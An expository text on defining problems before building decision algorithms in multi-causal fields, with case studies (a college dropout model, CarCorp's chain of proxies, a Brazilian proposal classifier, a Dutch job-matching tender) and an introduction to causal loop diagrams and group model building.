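# Defining the Problem Before Building an Algorithm: Pitfalls Where Outcomes Have Many Causes

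## What a problem definition contains and why it comes first

Hospitals, schools and welfare offices use algorithms to help decide who gets attention, money or a visit. Some are statistical models, which are fitted to past records and then applied to new cases. Others are rules that staff wrote, such as adding three points for a missed appointment and five for an earlier referral. Either way, the software computes one specific quantity for each person, but the people who asked for it usually started with a much vaguer goal, such as fewer readmissions, safer children or less poverty.

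Someone has to turn a loose aim into a specific quantity for the algorithm to compute. The choices they make in doing so are the *problem definition* (many authors say "problem formulation"): which decision the algorithm serves, what it computes, whom it covers, which data it uses and what will count as success. These choices come first because all later work takes them as given. Developers select data, fit a model and calculate its accuracy against whatever quantity the definition names. A mistake in the definition therefore carries over into the accuracy score, which can look excellent despite the mistake.

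### A college that wants fewer dropouts

Suppose a college loses 200 of its 1,000 first-year students before the second year, and the principal asks for an algorithm to reduce dropout. That goal is too vague to build an algorithm from, so someone has to ask what the college would do differently if it had the output. Say the advisers have time for 150 long meetings in week six and want to know whom to invite. Choosing those students gives the algorithm a *purpose*, meaning the decision or action it should improve, for whom, and in what respect. The meeting is an *intervention*, an action that someone takes to change an outcome.

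The invitations should presumably go to students who will leave without a degree unless somebody helps them. College registers don't record which students these are. Being such a student is a *construct*, something one cares about but cannot observe directly. The register does record whether each past student re-enrolled the following autumn. If the developers train a model to predict re-enrolment, then re-enrolment becomes the *target variable*. It is also a *proxy*, because it stands in for the construct. The proxy is flawed because it counts students who transfer to a better university or take sick leave as losses, and students who re-enrol but quit in November as successes.

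The model also needs predictors, the facts it bases its predictions on. These must exist by week six, which rules out the January exam results, though they would probably be the best predictors. This deadline is a *requirement*, a stated condition that the system must meet to serve its purpose.

| Choice | The college's answer | Another possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Fewer students leave without a degree | Fewer students leave this college |
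| Decision | Whom to invite to 150 meetings | Which courses get extra tutors |
| People covered | Full-time first-years | All students, part-time included |
| Construct | Will leave unless someone helps | Is struggling with the work |
| Target variable (a proxy) | Did not re-enrol next autumn | Earned under half the first-year credits |
| Predictors | Attendance, early marks and unpaid fees up to week five | Entry qualifications only |
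| Test of success | More students stay than would have stayed without the meetings | The model predicts re-enrolment accurately |

A developer could build working software from either column, using much the same records. The choice often depends on which is more convenient. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe an employer who wants personable sales staff but cannot say how to measure "personable". The employer uses sales figures instead because they are easy to monitor, which changes the task from hiring good people to predicting sales.

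Choosing a target does not fully define the problem. Sosa and Betancourt (2026) point out in *Statistics in the Age of AI* that the instruction "predict Y from X" does not specify the population, the time horizon, the interventions in force, how serious each kind of error is or the intended use. The college, for example, still has to decide by what date a student must leave to be counted, and whether the prediction assumes the present advising or none. Statisticians call the fully specified quantity the *estimand*.

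### How an accurate model can answer the wrong question

Accuracy measures how well a model predicts its target variable, while *validity* is how well the model estimates what its purpose requires. A model can be highly accurate and still have low validity.

Suppose that 80 of the 200 leavers had transferred elsewhere. Students who transfer tend to have good marks and perfect attendance, and a capable model may learn to pick them out. Each one it finds raises its measured accuracy but takes up a meeting that another student needed. Testing on fresh records does not reveal the problem, because their labels come from the same register. Passi and Barocas point out more generally that when training and test data share the same mislabelling, the performance figures measure only how well the model predicts the label, not the true outcome.

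Fixing the labels would still leave a second gap, between a student's risk of leaving and an adviser's ability to change the outcome. Some students will almost certainly leave whatever an adviser does, for instance because their family is moving abroad, yet a ranking by risk puts them at the top. Sosa and Betancourt describe a medical version, in which a system recommends treatment for the patients at highest risk, even though a patient's risk is different from how much treatment would help.

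### Fields where outcomes have many causes

Students leave because they are short of money, badly prepared, lonely, ill or working nights, and often for more than one of these reasons. Health, schooling and welfare are *multi-causal domains*, meaning fields in which several interacting causes produce an outcome and no one profession knows them all.

Causes can interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on another. A tutor may do nothing for a student who cannot afford the bus to campus, so acting on one cause alone can be useless even if it stands out in the records. Causes also feed back on each other. Poor marks discourage attendance and absence lowers marks, so which one looks like the cause may depend on the month when measurement starts. Effects can also be delayed. A badly chosen course in September can lead to withdrawal eighteen months later, when the student is already labelled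 as retained under a one-year target variable.

*Deconstructing Statistical Questions* (Hand, 1994) uses a dispute in psychiatry to show that even the word "interaction" needs a definition. Two teams analysed the same records of women in south-east London. Among women without an intimate relationship with a husband or boyfriend, 32% of those who had been through a severe life event developed depression within the year, against 3% of the others. Among women who had such a relationship, the figures were 11% and 1%. One team compared the differences between these rates, 29 and 10 percentage points, and concluded that relationship and event interact. The other team compared the ratios, which were about eleven in both groups, and concluded that they do not.

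Hand's diagnosis is that neither team had worked out precisely what it wanted to know. A service deciding where extra visits might prevent the most cases would care about the subtraction, since 29 extra cases per hundred women is a heavier load than 10. (The ratios are also fragile. Each of the two groups without a severe event contained only two cases of depression.)

Knowledge of the causes is also spread across different people. At the college, the finance office sees the unpaid fees, tutors see the marks, counsellors hear about the panic attacks, and perhaps only the students know about the night shifts. All of them are *domain experts*, people with working knowledge of the field where the system will run, including front-line staff and those the decisions affect. Kilmann and Mitroff, in *Problem Defining and the Consulting Process*, observe that most consultants are trained in only one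 or two disciplines, so they are badly placed to judge whether another approach would suit the client better. A specialist in group dynamics will tend to find trouble with group dynamics, and by the same logic a data scientist will tend to find a prediction problem.

### Seventy years of right answers to wrong questions

Statistics students learn early about two kinds of error: finding an effect that is not there and missing one that is. Kimball (1957), in *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting*, added a third, "giving the right answer to the wrong problem". Kimball drew mostly on experience as a consultant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

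An engineer once brought a statistician a list of 19 particle sizes, explained that the method could not detect anything smaller than 0.7, and asked how to estimate the mean and variance. The statistician was busy and handed over a reprint on samples that are missing their lowest values. But the 19 sizes were not a sample, because the engineer had let particles settle in a liquid and the timing of each reading fixed a size in advance. The percentage of particles larger than each size was the quantity that varied and needed analysing. The mistake surfaced only because one of the engineer's results fell far outside the range of a printed table.

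Kimball attributed the error to poor communication, and blamed both researchers who think a full explanation would be wasted on an outsider and statisticians who do not ask for one. Four anecdotes show that competent people make this error, but they cannot show how often. As Kimball recognized, people hear about such errors only when somebody corrects them.

Mitroff and Featheringham (1974), in *On systemic problem solving and the error of the third kind*, carried the idea beyond statistics and defined the error as a probability, namely the chance that somebody has answered a different problem from the one that needed solving. Calculating this probability seems to require already knowing the right problem, so the definition is more useful as a warning than as a measure.

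Kimball's engineer did have a right problem to solve, and a longer conversation would have found it. In *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) denied that social policy works this way. They called its problems "wicked", and several of the features they listed bear directly on algorithms. A wicked problem has no definitive description. The explanation one picks largely settles the remedy, so a college that blames money will fund bursaries and a college that blames preparation will hire tutors. Answers are also better or worse, never simply true or false, because a plural society has no undisputed public good to check them against. A student and a finance director, for example, may well disagree about whether a transfer to a better university is a failure.

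Rittel and Webber's argument implies that some disagreements about a definition are about what people want, and more data will not settle them. Some definitions are still wrong whatever people want, such as a target that counts sick leave as dropping out.

Hand argued that translating a client's question into a statistical one is among the hardest parts of an analysis. In one of the paper's examples, two cars of type 1 run 1 and 4 miles per gallon, an average of 2.5, while two cars of type 2 both run 2 miles per gallon, so type 1 looks better. In gallons per mile, however, type 1 uses 1 and 0.25, an average of 0.625, while type 2 uses 0.5, so type 2 looks better. Both calculations are correct. A driver with a fixed journey to make needs the second, but the analyst can only know that from how the car will be used.

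The same paper describes a drug trial for stomach ulcers in which the recovery rates depend on which patients are counted. Among patients who finished the course, 11 of 18 (61%) recovered on one drug and 13 of 15 (87%) on the other. If patients who quit because of side effects count as failures, the rates fall to 38% and 50%. The first pair of rates measures how well the drugs work in people who keep taking them, and the second measures what happens when a doctor prescribes them. Hand concluded that it is better to solve a known approximation to the right question than to solve an irrelevant question exactly.

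Hand was still making this argument in 2026, in an article for the statistics magazine Significance. Part of the article criticizes the misclassification rate, the share of cases a model gets wrong, because it treats all mistakes as equally serious. At the college, a rule that predicts nobody will leave is right 80% of the time.

Industry made problem definition a formal step but explained little about it. *CRISP-DM 1.0* (Chapman, Clinton et al., 2000), written for a consortium that included SPSS and DaimlerChrysler, set out a standard process for data mining that became the most widely adopted model of its kind. The first of its six phases, "business understanding", covers most of what a problem definition contains. The guide warns against producing right answers to the wrong questions and distinguishes business success from technical success.

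Its worked example turns a business goal, increasing catalogue sales to existing customers, into a data mining goal, predicting how many widgets a customer will buy given past purchases, demographic details and the price. On how to get from the first goal to the second, Chapman and colleagues do little more than tell readers to translate the business questions, name the type of problem, and consider redefining it. But meeting the second goal may not achieve the first, because a customer who would buy ten widgets anyway gets the highest prediction, and sending that customer a catalogue sells nothing extra. Domain experts appear in this phase mainly as people to ask about terminology and to book for later phases.

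Passi and Barocas call the conversion "underspecified in the extreme", which seems fair. Chapman and colleagues expected teams to move back and forth between phases, and people still disagree about whether a team can finish defining a problem before it starts building. Hall and Rapanotti, who write about software engineering, consider settling the definition early a risk in itself.

### Errors of definition and other errors

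Many algorithms fail for reasons unrelated to the problem definition. The data may be wrong because a clerk enters re-enrolments late, so that students who stayed look like leavers. A modelling error may occur if the model fits the quirks of one year's intake and does badly on the next. Or the model may be sound, but the college may use the list to withdraw scholarships, a purpose nobody designed it for. Sosa and Betancourt list a mismatch between the stated target and the scientific question as a source of error, alongside measurement, sampling and a misspecified model, and ask researchers to distinguish all four from errors of computation.

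One can isolate the mismatch by imagining that every record is correct, the model is as good as the data allow, and the staff use it exactly as its designers intended. Any error that remains is in the problem definition. For example, the college's model would still send transferring students to the advisers.

The problem definition is not always clearly separate from the data. Suppose the college now wants the number of true dropouts, but its register still shows only who failed to return. All 200 leavers may have dropped out, or 120 may have dropped out and 80 transferred. The register would be identical in both cases, so any calculation on it would give the same result in both and be wrong in at least one. Sosa and Betancourt prove more generally that when two states of the world produce the same distribution of data but differ in the target, no method can converge on the right value in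 both, however much data it gets. Training a larger model on the same register will therefore not help, but the college can obtain enrolment records from other institutions, add an assumption about how many leavers transfer, or change what it estimates.

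## Establishing what the system is for

People often request algorithms for others to use. A principal might ask on behalf of advisers, a ministry on behalf of caseworkers, or a software company on behalf of its customers. The request therefore tends to include a guess about what the users need, and the developers build on that guess because they need a starting point.

A typical misreading of a system's purpose starts with a vague goal, such as better service. A manager guesses what users would count as better. The records don't contain that, so the team picks a recorded quantity that seems close to it. If data on that quantity is also scarce, the team picks another quantity to stand in for it. Each step looks sensible next to the one before it, and people rarely compare the final choice with the original goal.

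### From better leads to a credit score above 500

Passi and Barocas documented all four steps at a large US e-commerce company they called DataVector. One of them worked there as a data scientist for six months in 2017 and collected more than 50 interviews and 400 pages of notes. DataVector owned a firm, "CarCorp", that collected details of people who wanted car loans but had poor credit or little credit history. CarCorp sold these details, known as leads, to car dealers. Its project manager, Brian (a pseudonym, like the company names), wanted data science to "improve the quality" of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

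Nobody had settled what lead quality meant. Some staff thought it depended on a person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, and they narrowed this to whether the dealer could arrange finance for the person. The definition reflected what the business team thought dealers wanted. Dealers had different approval rules, so a good lead for one could be worthless to another. The task therefore became matching each person with the dealer most likely to finance them.

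To learn this from past records, the data scientists needed to know whom each dealer had approved. CarCorp had handled almost two million leads in 2017, but few dealers reported back on what happened next, and they had little reason to. The data scientists concluded that they could not do the matching and urged the business team to start collecting dealers' decisions. Meanwhile, both teams looked for a possible substitute in the existing database.

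They settled on credit scores, which weigh heavily in dealers' decisions. CarCorp had scores for only about 10% of its leads, and US law barred it from getting exact scores from the credit bureaus without each person's consent. The scores it had were ranges from partner firms and lending agencies. The new plan was to predict scores for the other 90%.

The partners' ranges differed, so one might use 476 to 525 and another 451 to 500. While Alex, a data scientist, was trying to reconcile them, the business analysts suggested a shortcut. Market research and word of mouth suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chance of approval, so the model only had to predict whether a person scored above or below 500. But a person in the 476 to 525 range could be on either side of 500, and those were the people CarCorp most needed to classify correctly. Alex's best models did slightly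 better than chance. Free data on incomes and tax returns by postcode did not help. A credit bureau sold richer data, but the team could not tell whether it would help without buying it, and decided against buying it. Two months later the company halted the project.

The participants disagreed about why the project failed. Alex blamed the data. Ron, a business analyst, thought colleagues had expected "magic" from data science and that the problem itself was too hard. Everyone who came to CarCorp had trouble getting credit, so the model had to distinguish bad credit scores from slightly less bad ones. In Ron's view, people with good credit are much alike because they pay their bills and have a steady income, while bad credit has thousands of causes, from gambling to divorce, and few appear in any database.

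Both explanations are plausible, but both are about predicting credit scores. Passi and Barocas observe that Ron's account starts from the last version of the problem and leaves out the original difficulty of defining a good lead. No one was still discussing whether dealers would have stayed with CarCorp in return for more people with credit scores above 500.

In what Passi and Barocas call a chain of proxies, a score above 500 stood in for a dealer's decision, which stood in for financeability, which stood in for quality. Errors can accumulate along such a chain. If each of the three links holds for 90% of leads and the errors all fall on different people, 30% of leads carry the wrong label before the model makes any mistakes. That is the worst case, since some errors may cancel out. The model's accuracy score doesn't measure these labeling errors, so the chain needs to be checked from end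 to end.

The substitutions also changed who could benefit. Under the matching plan, nearly everyone had some chance of being sent to a dealer. With the 500 cut-off, people below it might reach no dealer, even if some dealers had financed people like them before. But the matching plan was not clearly fairer, because it would have copied dealers' past preferences, including their prejudices. With the cut-off, dealers might have seen people they used to overlook. The staff never explicitly debated these ethical questions.

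Passi and Barocas do not blame the staff for failing to translate the goal perfectly, since they think no perfect translation exists. Quite possibly, no version of the task would have worked with CarCorp's data. The company was lucky in one way, because the model failed visibly. If credit scores had been easy to predict, CarCorp could have launched an accurate model without ever learning whether it gave dealers what they wanted.

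### What the people who build these systems report

One halted project cannot show whether this is common. The best-known broader study is *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects*, published in 2024 by the US research organisation RAND. Its researchers interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers from industry and academia, all with at least five years' experience of building AI or machine learning models. They reported five root causes of failure. The first on their list was that people in the organisation misunderstand, or fail to communicate, which problem they need AI to solve. The others were missing data, a preference for new technology over solving useful problems, weak infrastructure, and tasks beyond what the technology could do.

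The researchers gave the example of business leaders who ask for an algorithm to set a product's price. The leaders need the price that earns the most profit, but a data scientist who doesn't know the business may well meet the request as worded with software that finds the price that sells the most units. RAND therefore recommended that organisations make sure their technical staff understand a project's purpose and setting, and that leaders commit each team to one specific problem for at least a year.

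The RAND study did not measure how often AI projects fail, though many people know it for a failure rate. RAND's newsletter mentioned that "by some estimates" more than 80% of AI projects fail, twice the rate for other IT projects. The press then reported this as a result of the research, for example in Tom's Hardware's *Research shows more than 80% of AI projects fail*. Sixty-five interviews about why projects fail cannot establish a failure rate, which would require a list of projects chosen without regard to how they ended and an agreed definition of failure. One interviewee may have had ten failed projects in mind, and two others may have described the same one. The interviewees also all built models, and people who do so are probably quicker to notice a manager's confusion than their own misreading of a problem. The study is good evidence that projects fail because people misunderstand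 the problem, but weak evidence of how often this happens.

Surveys reach more people but have some of the same limits. Kalinowski, Mendez and colleagues (2024), in *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering*, surveyed 188 practitioners in 25 countries about seven phases of a machine learning project, from understanding the problem to monitoring the finished model. Respondents rated understanding the problem as the most important and most complex phase. Their answers to an open question about what went wrong in that phase included unclear goals, developers who did not understand the business, and customers who took little part. *Status Quo and Problems of Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (2023), an earlier report on the same survey and so not separate evidence, counted 262 written answers about this phase, with up to three allowed per person.

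The survey may also help explain why misreadings last. Project leaders and data scientists did most of the work on requirements, and the most common place to record them was an interactive notebook, a file that mixes program code with comments. A nurse or a caseworker would be unlikely to open one, let alone correct it. Kalinowski and colleagues also summarize a Japanese survey of 278 people, published in 2019. Its respondents singled out decision-making with customers as something their existing methods handled poorly.

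According to Stanford HAI's *Why Corporate AI Projects Succeed or Fail*, Arvind Karunakaran and two colleagues followed software developers at a multinational fashion company from October 2019 to December 2023. They traced disappointing results to the very early exchanges between developers and other staff.

### A classifier without a user

The most detailed recent account is *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues, 2026), which uses 43 project records and interviews with six participants to reconstruct 15 months of work on software for the Brazilian government's online public consultation platform. The software was meant to sort citizens' proposals by theme, and the platform had received over 60,000 of them by March 2026.

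Nobody in government had asked for the classifier. The technical team offered it, and officials approved it. One director recalled that they did so partly because outsiders expected the platform to have AI, which was "almost a certificate that you are riding the wave". The team built and assessed the classifier before anyone had decided whether managers would use the themes to write reports or citizens would get recommendations based on them, and nobody ever designed the service for citizens.

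Without a user, the team had no good way to choose the themes. A list of categories passed between the government body, the developers and the moderators, and when it seemed nearly finished, somebody rejected it, saying "that's not at all what I want". The team then adopted a vocabulary that federal agencies already used. The director considered this merely the best one available and criticized it for using the language of administrators rather than that of the citizens who had written the proposals. For simplicity, the team limited each proposal to two themes, although one engineer said a proposal might belong to three or four.

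Ferreira and colleagues counted 95 requirements and criteria that had guided the project in some way. The team had written down 38 of them, but none of the 17 that described what would make the project worthwhile. One participant had expected "a high hit rate" but admitted that nobody had defined one, and also said that nobody had evaluated whether the feature was useful.

This is an insider's account, since Ferreira worked on the team and interviewed colleagues. The researchers did not speak to citizens or ministry managers. Still, much of the evidence comes from dated records that people made for their own use before they knew how the project would turn out. These records are less affected by memory and blame than the interviews and surveys are.

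### How wrong assumptions get into a specification

Writing requirements down does not make them correct. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, use a distinction that the software researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson drew between three kinds of statement. Requirements (R) are what people want to be true once the system is in use. The specification (S) is what the machine must do. Domain assumptions (D) are what has to be true of the surroundings, whatever the machine does. The relation between them is

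D, S ⊨ R

which means that if the assumptions hold and the machine meets its specification, then people get what they wanted. If D is false, the machine can do everything in S and people may still not get R. For example, a car that brakes whenever it detects a pedestrian crossing will keep pedestrians safe only if the crossing is visible.

In public services, the specification is often a tender, the set of documents in which an agency tells outside companies what it wants to buy. The Dutch public employment agency, UWV, published a 17-document tender for software to match jobseekers with vacancies according to their skills. *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (de Troya, Kernahan and colleagues, 2025) analysed the six documents that covered what the system should do.

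They define a *misabstraction* as a description that leaves out something critical about the setting and so causes problems once the system is in use there. To find one, they look for a fact missing from the description, then ask how its absence distorts the developers' picture of the setting, what the finished system will be unable to do as a result, and whom that will affect. They apply these questions to the algorithm, its daily operation, the organisation around it, and the laws and norms that govern it, and find an omission at each level.

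The omission in daily operation fits Zave and Jackson's scheme well. UWV wanted caseworkers to report poor matches so that the supplier could correct them. Correcting poor matches is the requirement, and a feedback channel is the specification. The unstated assumption is that caseworkers can see why the software suggested a particular job, since otherwise they can hardly say what is wrong with the match. UWV did not clearly ask for such explanations. If caseworkers cannot interpret the matches, they may send no feedback, and the supplier may take their silence to mean that the matches are good.

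For the algorithm itself, UWV claimed that standardized data would improve the quality of results but did not say how quality would be measured or set a minimum, so a supplier could meet the contract with useless recommendations. UWV also included no way for jobseekers to complain about the system. It cited data protection law but not anti-discrimination law, which limits the purposes a system may serve even if the buyer doesn't mention it.

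De Troya and colleagues argue that such gaps cause further problems. Without a measure of quality, no one would notice if the software worked worse for some groups of jobseekers. The affected jobseekers would have nowhere to complain, so they would take their frustration to their caseworkers, who could not explain the matches. UWV had documented security and privacy in detail, so the gaps were not due to a general reluctance to write things down.

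The suppliers had not yet built the system, so the spread of these errors is a prediction, and nobody has observed any harm. Some of what the tender leaves out may also exist in practice. UWV may already have a complaints office, as de Troya and colleagues acknowledge. They reply that the supplier would not know how the new software should connect to it, and that complaints staff might not understand the software well enough to help. That seems a fair reply on complaints, but it is weaker on discrimination, because a competent supplier of recruitment software should know that anti-discrimination law exists.

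De Troya and colleagues built on five "traps" from *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019). The list responded to computer scientists who tried to make algorithms fair by looking only at their inputs and outputs, but most of it applies to any goal, not only fairness. The running example is software that some US courts use to predict whether a defendant will miss a hearing, to help judges decide whom to release before trial.

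| Trap | The mistake | In the court example |
|---|---|---|
| Solutionism | Assuming that technology is the best answer | Releasing people charged with non-violent crimes by default might make the score unnecessary |
| Ripple effect | Ignoring how the tool will change people's behaviour | Judges may defer to the score because it looks rigorous |
| Formalism | Replacing a disputed idea with a formula | Equal error rates across groups do not give a defendant a chance to contest the score |
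| Portability | Reusing a tool made for another setting | Concerns about fairness may differ from one court district to the next |
| Framing | Modelling too little of the system | A guarantee of fair scores can fail if the judge follows only some of them |

Selbst and colleagues presented the traps in the opposite order, starting with framing, but recommended checking them in roughly the order shown here. A team that begins with the technology and gradually adds more of its surroundings never asks whether to build anything. The list is hard to apply because those surroundings have no natural boundary. Selbst and colleagues admit that designing for every social circumstance is impossible, and suggest that designers include at least one human or institutional element along with the technical ones, but they don't specify which.

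### A purpose statement

For most systems that support a decision, the most useful thing to state is the decision itself. *Asking the Right Questions* (2026), from INFORMS, the professional association for operations research and analytics, advises sponsors to demand a clear written problem statement before anyone pulls data. One of its examples is a retailer whose executives wanted a "personalization engine" but could not agree on what personalization meant. The team could not run a controlled test because nobody had defined success, and the project never produced anything the company could use. In PerSpecML, a method for specifying machine learning systems, the "system objectives" similarly cover what the system should achieve and how people will evaluate its success, as *Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) explains.

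The Brazilian case is a reason not to expect too much of such a document. People there recognized useless categories when they saw them but could not say in advance what a useful one would be. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that teams discover requirements partly through experiments, which suggests that a statement written on day one will be incomplete. But some questions can be answered without a model. Before writing any code, the Brazilian team could have asked who would read the themes and what that person would do with them. A reasonable compromise is to answer a few such questions at the start and revise the answers when early results prove them wrong.

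Five questions cover most of what a developer needs to know about a system's purpose: who decides, what they can do, how many cases they can handle, what happens without the system, and what would count as success. The table lists the answers for an imaginary employment service that wants a job-matching tool, using invented numbers.

| Question | Too vague | Specific enough to build from |
|---|---|---|
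| Who decides? | The employment service | A caseworker chooses which vacancies to raise at the first meeting, and the jobseeker chooses whether to apply |
| What can they do? | Improve matching | Suggest vacancies, or offer a place on one of four training courses |
| How many cases can they handle? | All jobseekers | 40 new jobseekers a month per caseworker, with time to discuss three vacancies each |
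| What happens without the system? | Matching is slow | Caseworkers search by job title, and 35% of jobseekers are in work after six months |
| What would count as success? | Better matches | At least 40% are in work after six months, compared with 35% among similar jobseekers whose caseworkers still search by job title, and no group does worse than before |

Because the caseworker and the jobseeker both make decisions, a vacancy that the jobseeker would never accept is a bad suggestion, even if it impresses the caseworker. The training courses matter because a tool that only ranks vacancies can't help someone who is qualified for none of them. The time limit means that developers should judge the tool only by its top three suggestions.

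The service can use the last two answers to judge whether the tool is worth having. Going from 35% to 40% would mean two more people in work for every 40 that a caseworker sees. The service can weigh that against the price of the software, or against the gain from spending the same money on more caseworkers. Without the 35%, nobody could tell whether 40% was an improvement. Both figures also have to cover the same months, since a good year for employers would raise the share in work with or without the software.

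It helps to record who gave each answer and how they know. At CarCorp, the source for "dealers want people they can finance" would have been "our business team", which would have shown that the answer was a guess. A few phone calls to dealers could have tested it before anyone looked for credit scores. If an answer comes only from the manager who requested the system, somebody should also ask the people who will use the system and those it will affect.

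### Signs of a misread purpose

The following signs come mainly from the cases above, most of which are projects that went badly. A healthy project may also show one or two of these signs, so they are reasons to revisit the purpose statement rather than proof that a project will fail.

- The request names a technology ("we need AI on the platform") and nobody can name a person who will do something differently because of the output.
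- Two managers, asked separately what success would look like, describe different things.
- The team changed what the model predicts because data ran short, and did not ask the intended users whether the new quantity would still help them.
- Every written criterion is technical, such as an accuracy score or a response time, and none describes a change in anyone's life or work.
- People who know the field look at a sample of good-scoring results and say that this is not what they meant.
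- Users send no feedback, and the developers count this as approval. In Brazil, the team had hoped to compare another model's predictions with the decisions of the platform's moderators, but "never got feedback from them".
- When the project runs into trouble, everyone discusses how to predict the target better and no one mentions the original goal.

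## Mapping the causes with people who know different parts of them

A purpose statement contains beliefs about causes that usually nobody has written down. When the college invites students to meet an adviser, it assumes that the conversation can change whether they stay, and by counting re-enrolments the following autumn, it assumes that the meeting works within a year. *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics* (Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020) calls such beliefs *causal theories*. People form them from their own experience, so a product manager's theory tends to leave out causes he or she hasn't encountered. For example, a health algorithm that used past spending as a stand-in for need relied on the belief that only illness affects what patients spend.

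One profession's theory can fail because of something that people in another profession see every day. In 2000 the Dutch prison service, which was short of cells, made prisoners eligible for release after 90% of their sentence, and in 2003 it lowered this to 70%, expecting shorter stays to free up cells. Rouwette and Franco, in *Engaged Decision Making* (2024), describe a judge who learned of the policy after recognising a suspect who had recently gone to prison for an earlier crime. The judge expected colleagues to respond with longer sentences. A judge who wants an offender to serve nine months would pass a sentence of ten months under the 90% rule but about thirteen under the 70% rule, so the change would free no cells. An algorithm that chose prisoners for early release could meet its specification and still not relieve the shortage.

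The college could have a similar blind spot. Suppose it withdraws bursaries from students whose marks fall. A student who is short of money takes night shifts, misses morning classes, gets lower marks, loses the bursary and takes more shifts. This is an example of *feedback*, where a change has effects that eventually act back on the thing that changed. No single office sees the whole sequence. A *causal map*, a diagram of what a group believes causes what, lets people combine what they each know and notice such loops.

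### Drawing a lending system

The most common type of causal map with feedback is the *causal loop diagram*. It comes from system dynamics, a method that Jay Forrester developed at MIT in the 1950s to study how decisions, delays and feedback make organisations grow or fluctuate.

In the diagram, a variable is anything that can rise or fall, and an arrow means one variable affects another. A plus sign on the arrow means the two move in the same direction if nothing else changes, and a minus sign means they move in opposite directions. Two short parallel lines across an arrow mark a delay long enough to matter.

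Martin and colleagues use a simplified lending system as their example and develop it most fully in *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary* (2020). One can draw the system an arrow at a time, starting from the average credit score of a group of people.

| Arrow | Sign | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Average credit score → loans received | + | Lenders approve more people who have high scores |
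| Loans received → borrowers | + | New loans add borrowers |
| Borrowers → payments made | + | More borrowers make more payments |
| Payments made → average credit score | + (delayed) | Repaying slowly builds a good credit record |
| Borrowers → loan defaults | + | Some borrowers fail to repay |
| Loan defaults → average credit score | − | A default lowers the score |

The first four arrows form a *reinforcing loop*, marked R, which amplifies any change, including a fall. A higher score brings more loans, more borrowers, more payments and then a still higher score. The loop that runs through defaults is a *balancing loop*, marked B, which counteracts change. A higher score brings more loans and more borrowers, but also more defaults, which lower the score. A loop is reinforcing if it has an even number of minus signs (including zero) and balancing if it has an odd number.

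The team at CarCorp treated credit scores as facts to predict. The diagram shows that the scores are also partly a result of earlier lending. It can also include factors nobody records, such as night shifts. Martin and colleagues advise against leaving a variable out for lack of data, because that amounts to assuming it has no effect.

### Adding numbers

Modellers draw a *stock and flow diagram* to work out which loop is stronger, since a loop diagram does not show this. A stock is a quantity that builds up or drains away, such as the number of borrowers. Flows are the rates that change it, such as new loans per year. Small clouds mark the edges of the model. In the lending example, people who default leave the model through a cloud and are assumed to have no further effect. A debt adviser might well dispute that assumption.

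The diagram corresponds to a set of equations. If O is the number of borrowers, r the rate at which people receive loans, p the rate at which they pay them off and f the rate at which they default, then

O(t) = O(0) + ∫₀ᵗ (r − p − f) dt

The number of borrowers now is the starting number plus everyone who has joined, minus everyone who has left. Each rate of joining or leaving needs its own equation. Martin and colleagues calculate the number of people who pay off their loans each year as p = O × x / y, where O is the number of borrowers, x is the probability of repayment and y is the average length of a loan in years. With 1,000 borrowers, a probability of 0.8 and five-year loans, 160 people pay off their loans each year.

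The following simpler version, with invented numbers, shows how the loops work. Groups A and B both start with an average score of 550. Group A repays 80% of its loans and group B repays 60%. Each year the lender makes two loans to a group for every point its average score is above 500. Each repaid loan raises the group's average by 0.15 points and each default lowers it by 0.35. All loans end within the year.

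| Year | Loans to A | A's score at year end | Loans to B | B's score at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 555.0 | 100 | 545.0 |
| 2 | 110 | 560.5 | 90 | 540.5 |
| 3 | 121 | 566.6 | 81 | 536.5 |
| 4 | 133 | 573.2 | 73 | 532.8 |

If scores did not respond to lending, both groups would get 100 loans every year. With feedback, group A gets almost twice as many as group B by year four, even though the lender applies the same rule to both. B's score also falls a little less each year through the balancing loop, because fewer people in the group get loans and those without a loan cannot default on one.

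The result depends heavily on the numbers. If a default subtracted 0.2 points instead of 0.35, group B would gain a point for every 100 loans, and its score would rise.

Martin and colleagues simulated 20 years of lending to two groups with the same repayment probabilities, 0.8 and 0.6. In year 10 the lender either halved the credit score it required or gave people with low scores longer to repay. Both changes raised the lender's profits by almost the same amount, so someone looking only at profits would have no reason to prefer either. But longer terms raised both groups' scores, especially group B's, while the lower requirement widened the gap between the groups.

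Martin and colleagues conclude that the lower requirement harmed group B, but their results support only the weaker claim that it did not stop the gap from widening. The scores followed almost the same path when the lender changed nothing. The inputs were also illustrative values, so the simulation demonstrates the method but is not a basis for a real lender's decisions.

People are bad at working out such consequences in their heads. *How Do We Learn from System Dynamics Models?* (O'Neill, Keith and colleagues, 2026) cites decades of laboratory experiments in which people misread feedback, gave too little attention to delays and misjudged how quantities accumulate, even in fairly simple systems.

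### How a group builds a map

*Group model building* is a procedure for drawing these diagrams with the people who know the problem. Rouwette and Franco recommend six to fifteen participants, a facilitator who runs the discussion and a modeller who draws the map on a shared screen. The work has six steps:

1. The group sketches the problem as a graph over time, often with a hoped-for and a feared future. Modellers call this graph the *reference mode*.
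2. Each person writes down variables that might matter, and the group then pools them.
3. The group connects the variables one arrow at a time, usually starting with the causes of the problem and then moving on to its effects.
4. The group checks each loop as a whole, since people sometimes accept every arrow in a loop but not the loop itself.
5. The modeller and the group compare the map with other evidence.
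6. The group marks which variables its members can control and which ones they want to change.

Rouwette used this procedure at Sioo, a Dutch management school that wanted to understand its revenues from 2013 to 2018. There were two sessions, each with about three hours of work. Twelve employees and outside lecturers came to the first, which produced a draft map. The facilitators wrote up the map in a workbook with questions for the second session, where participants extended it in small groups and discussed what to do. A final report followed.

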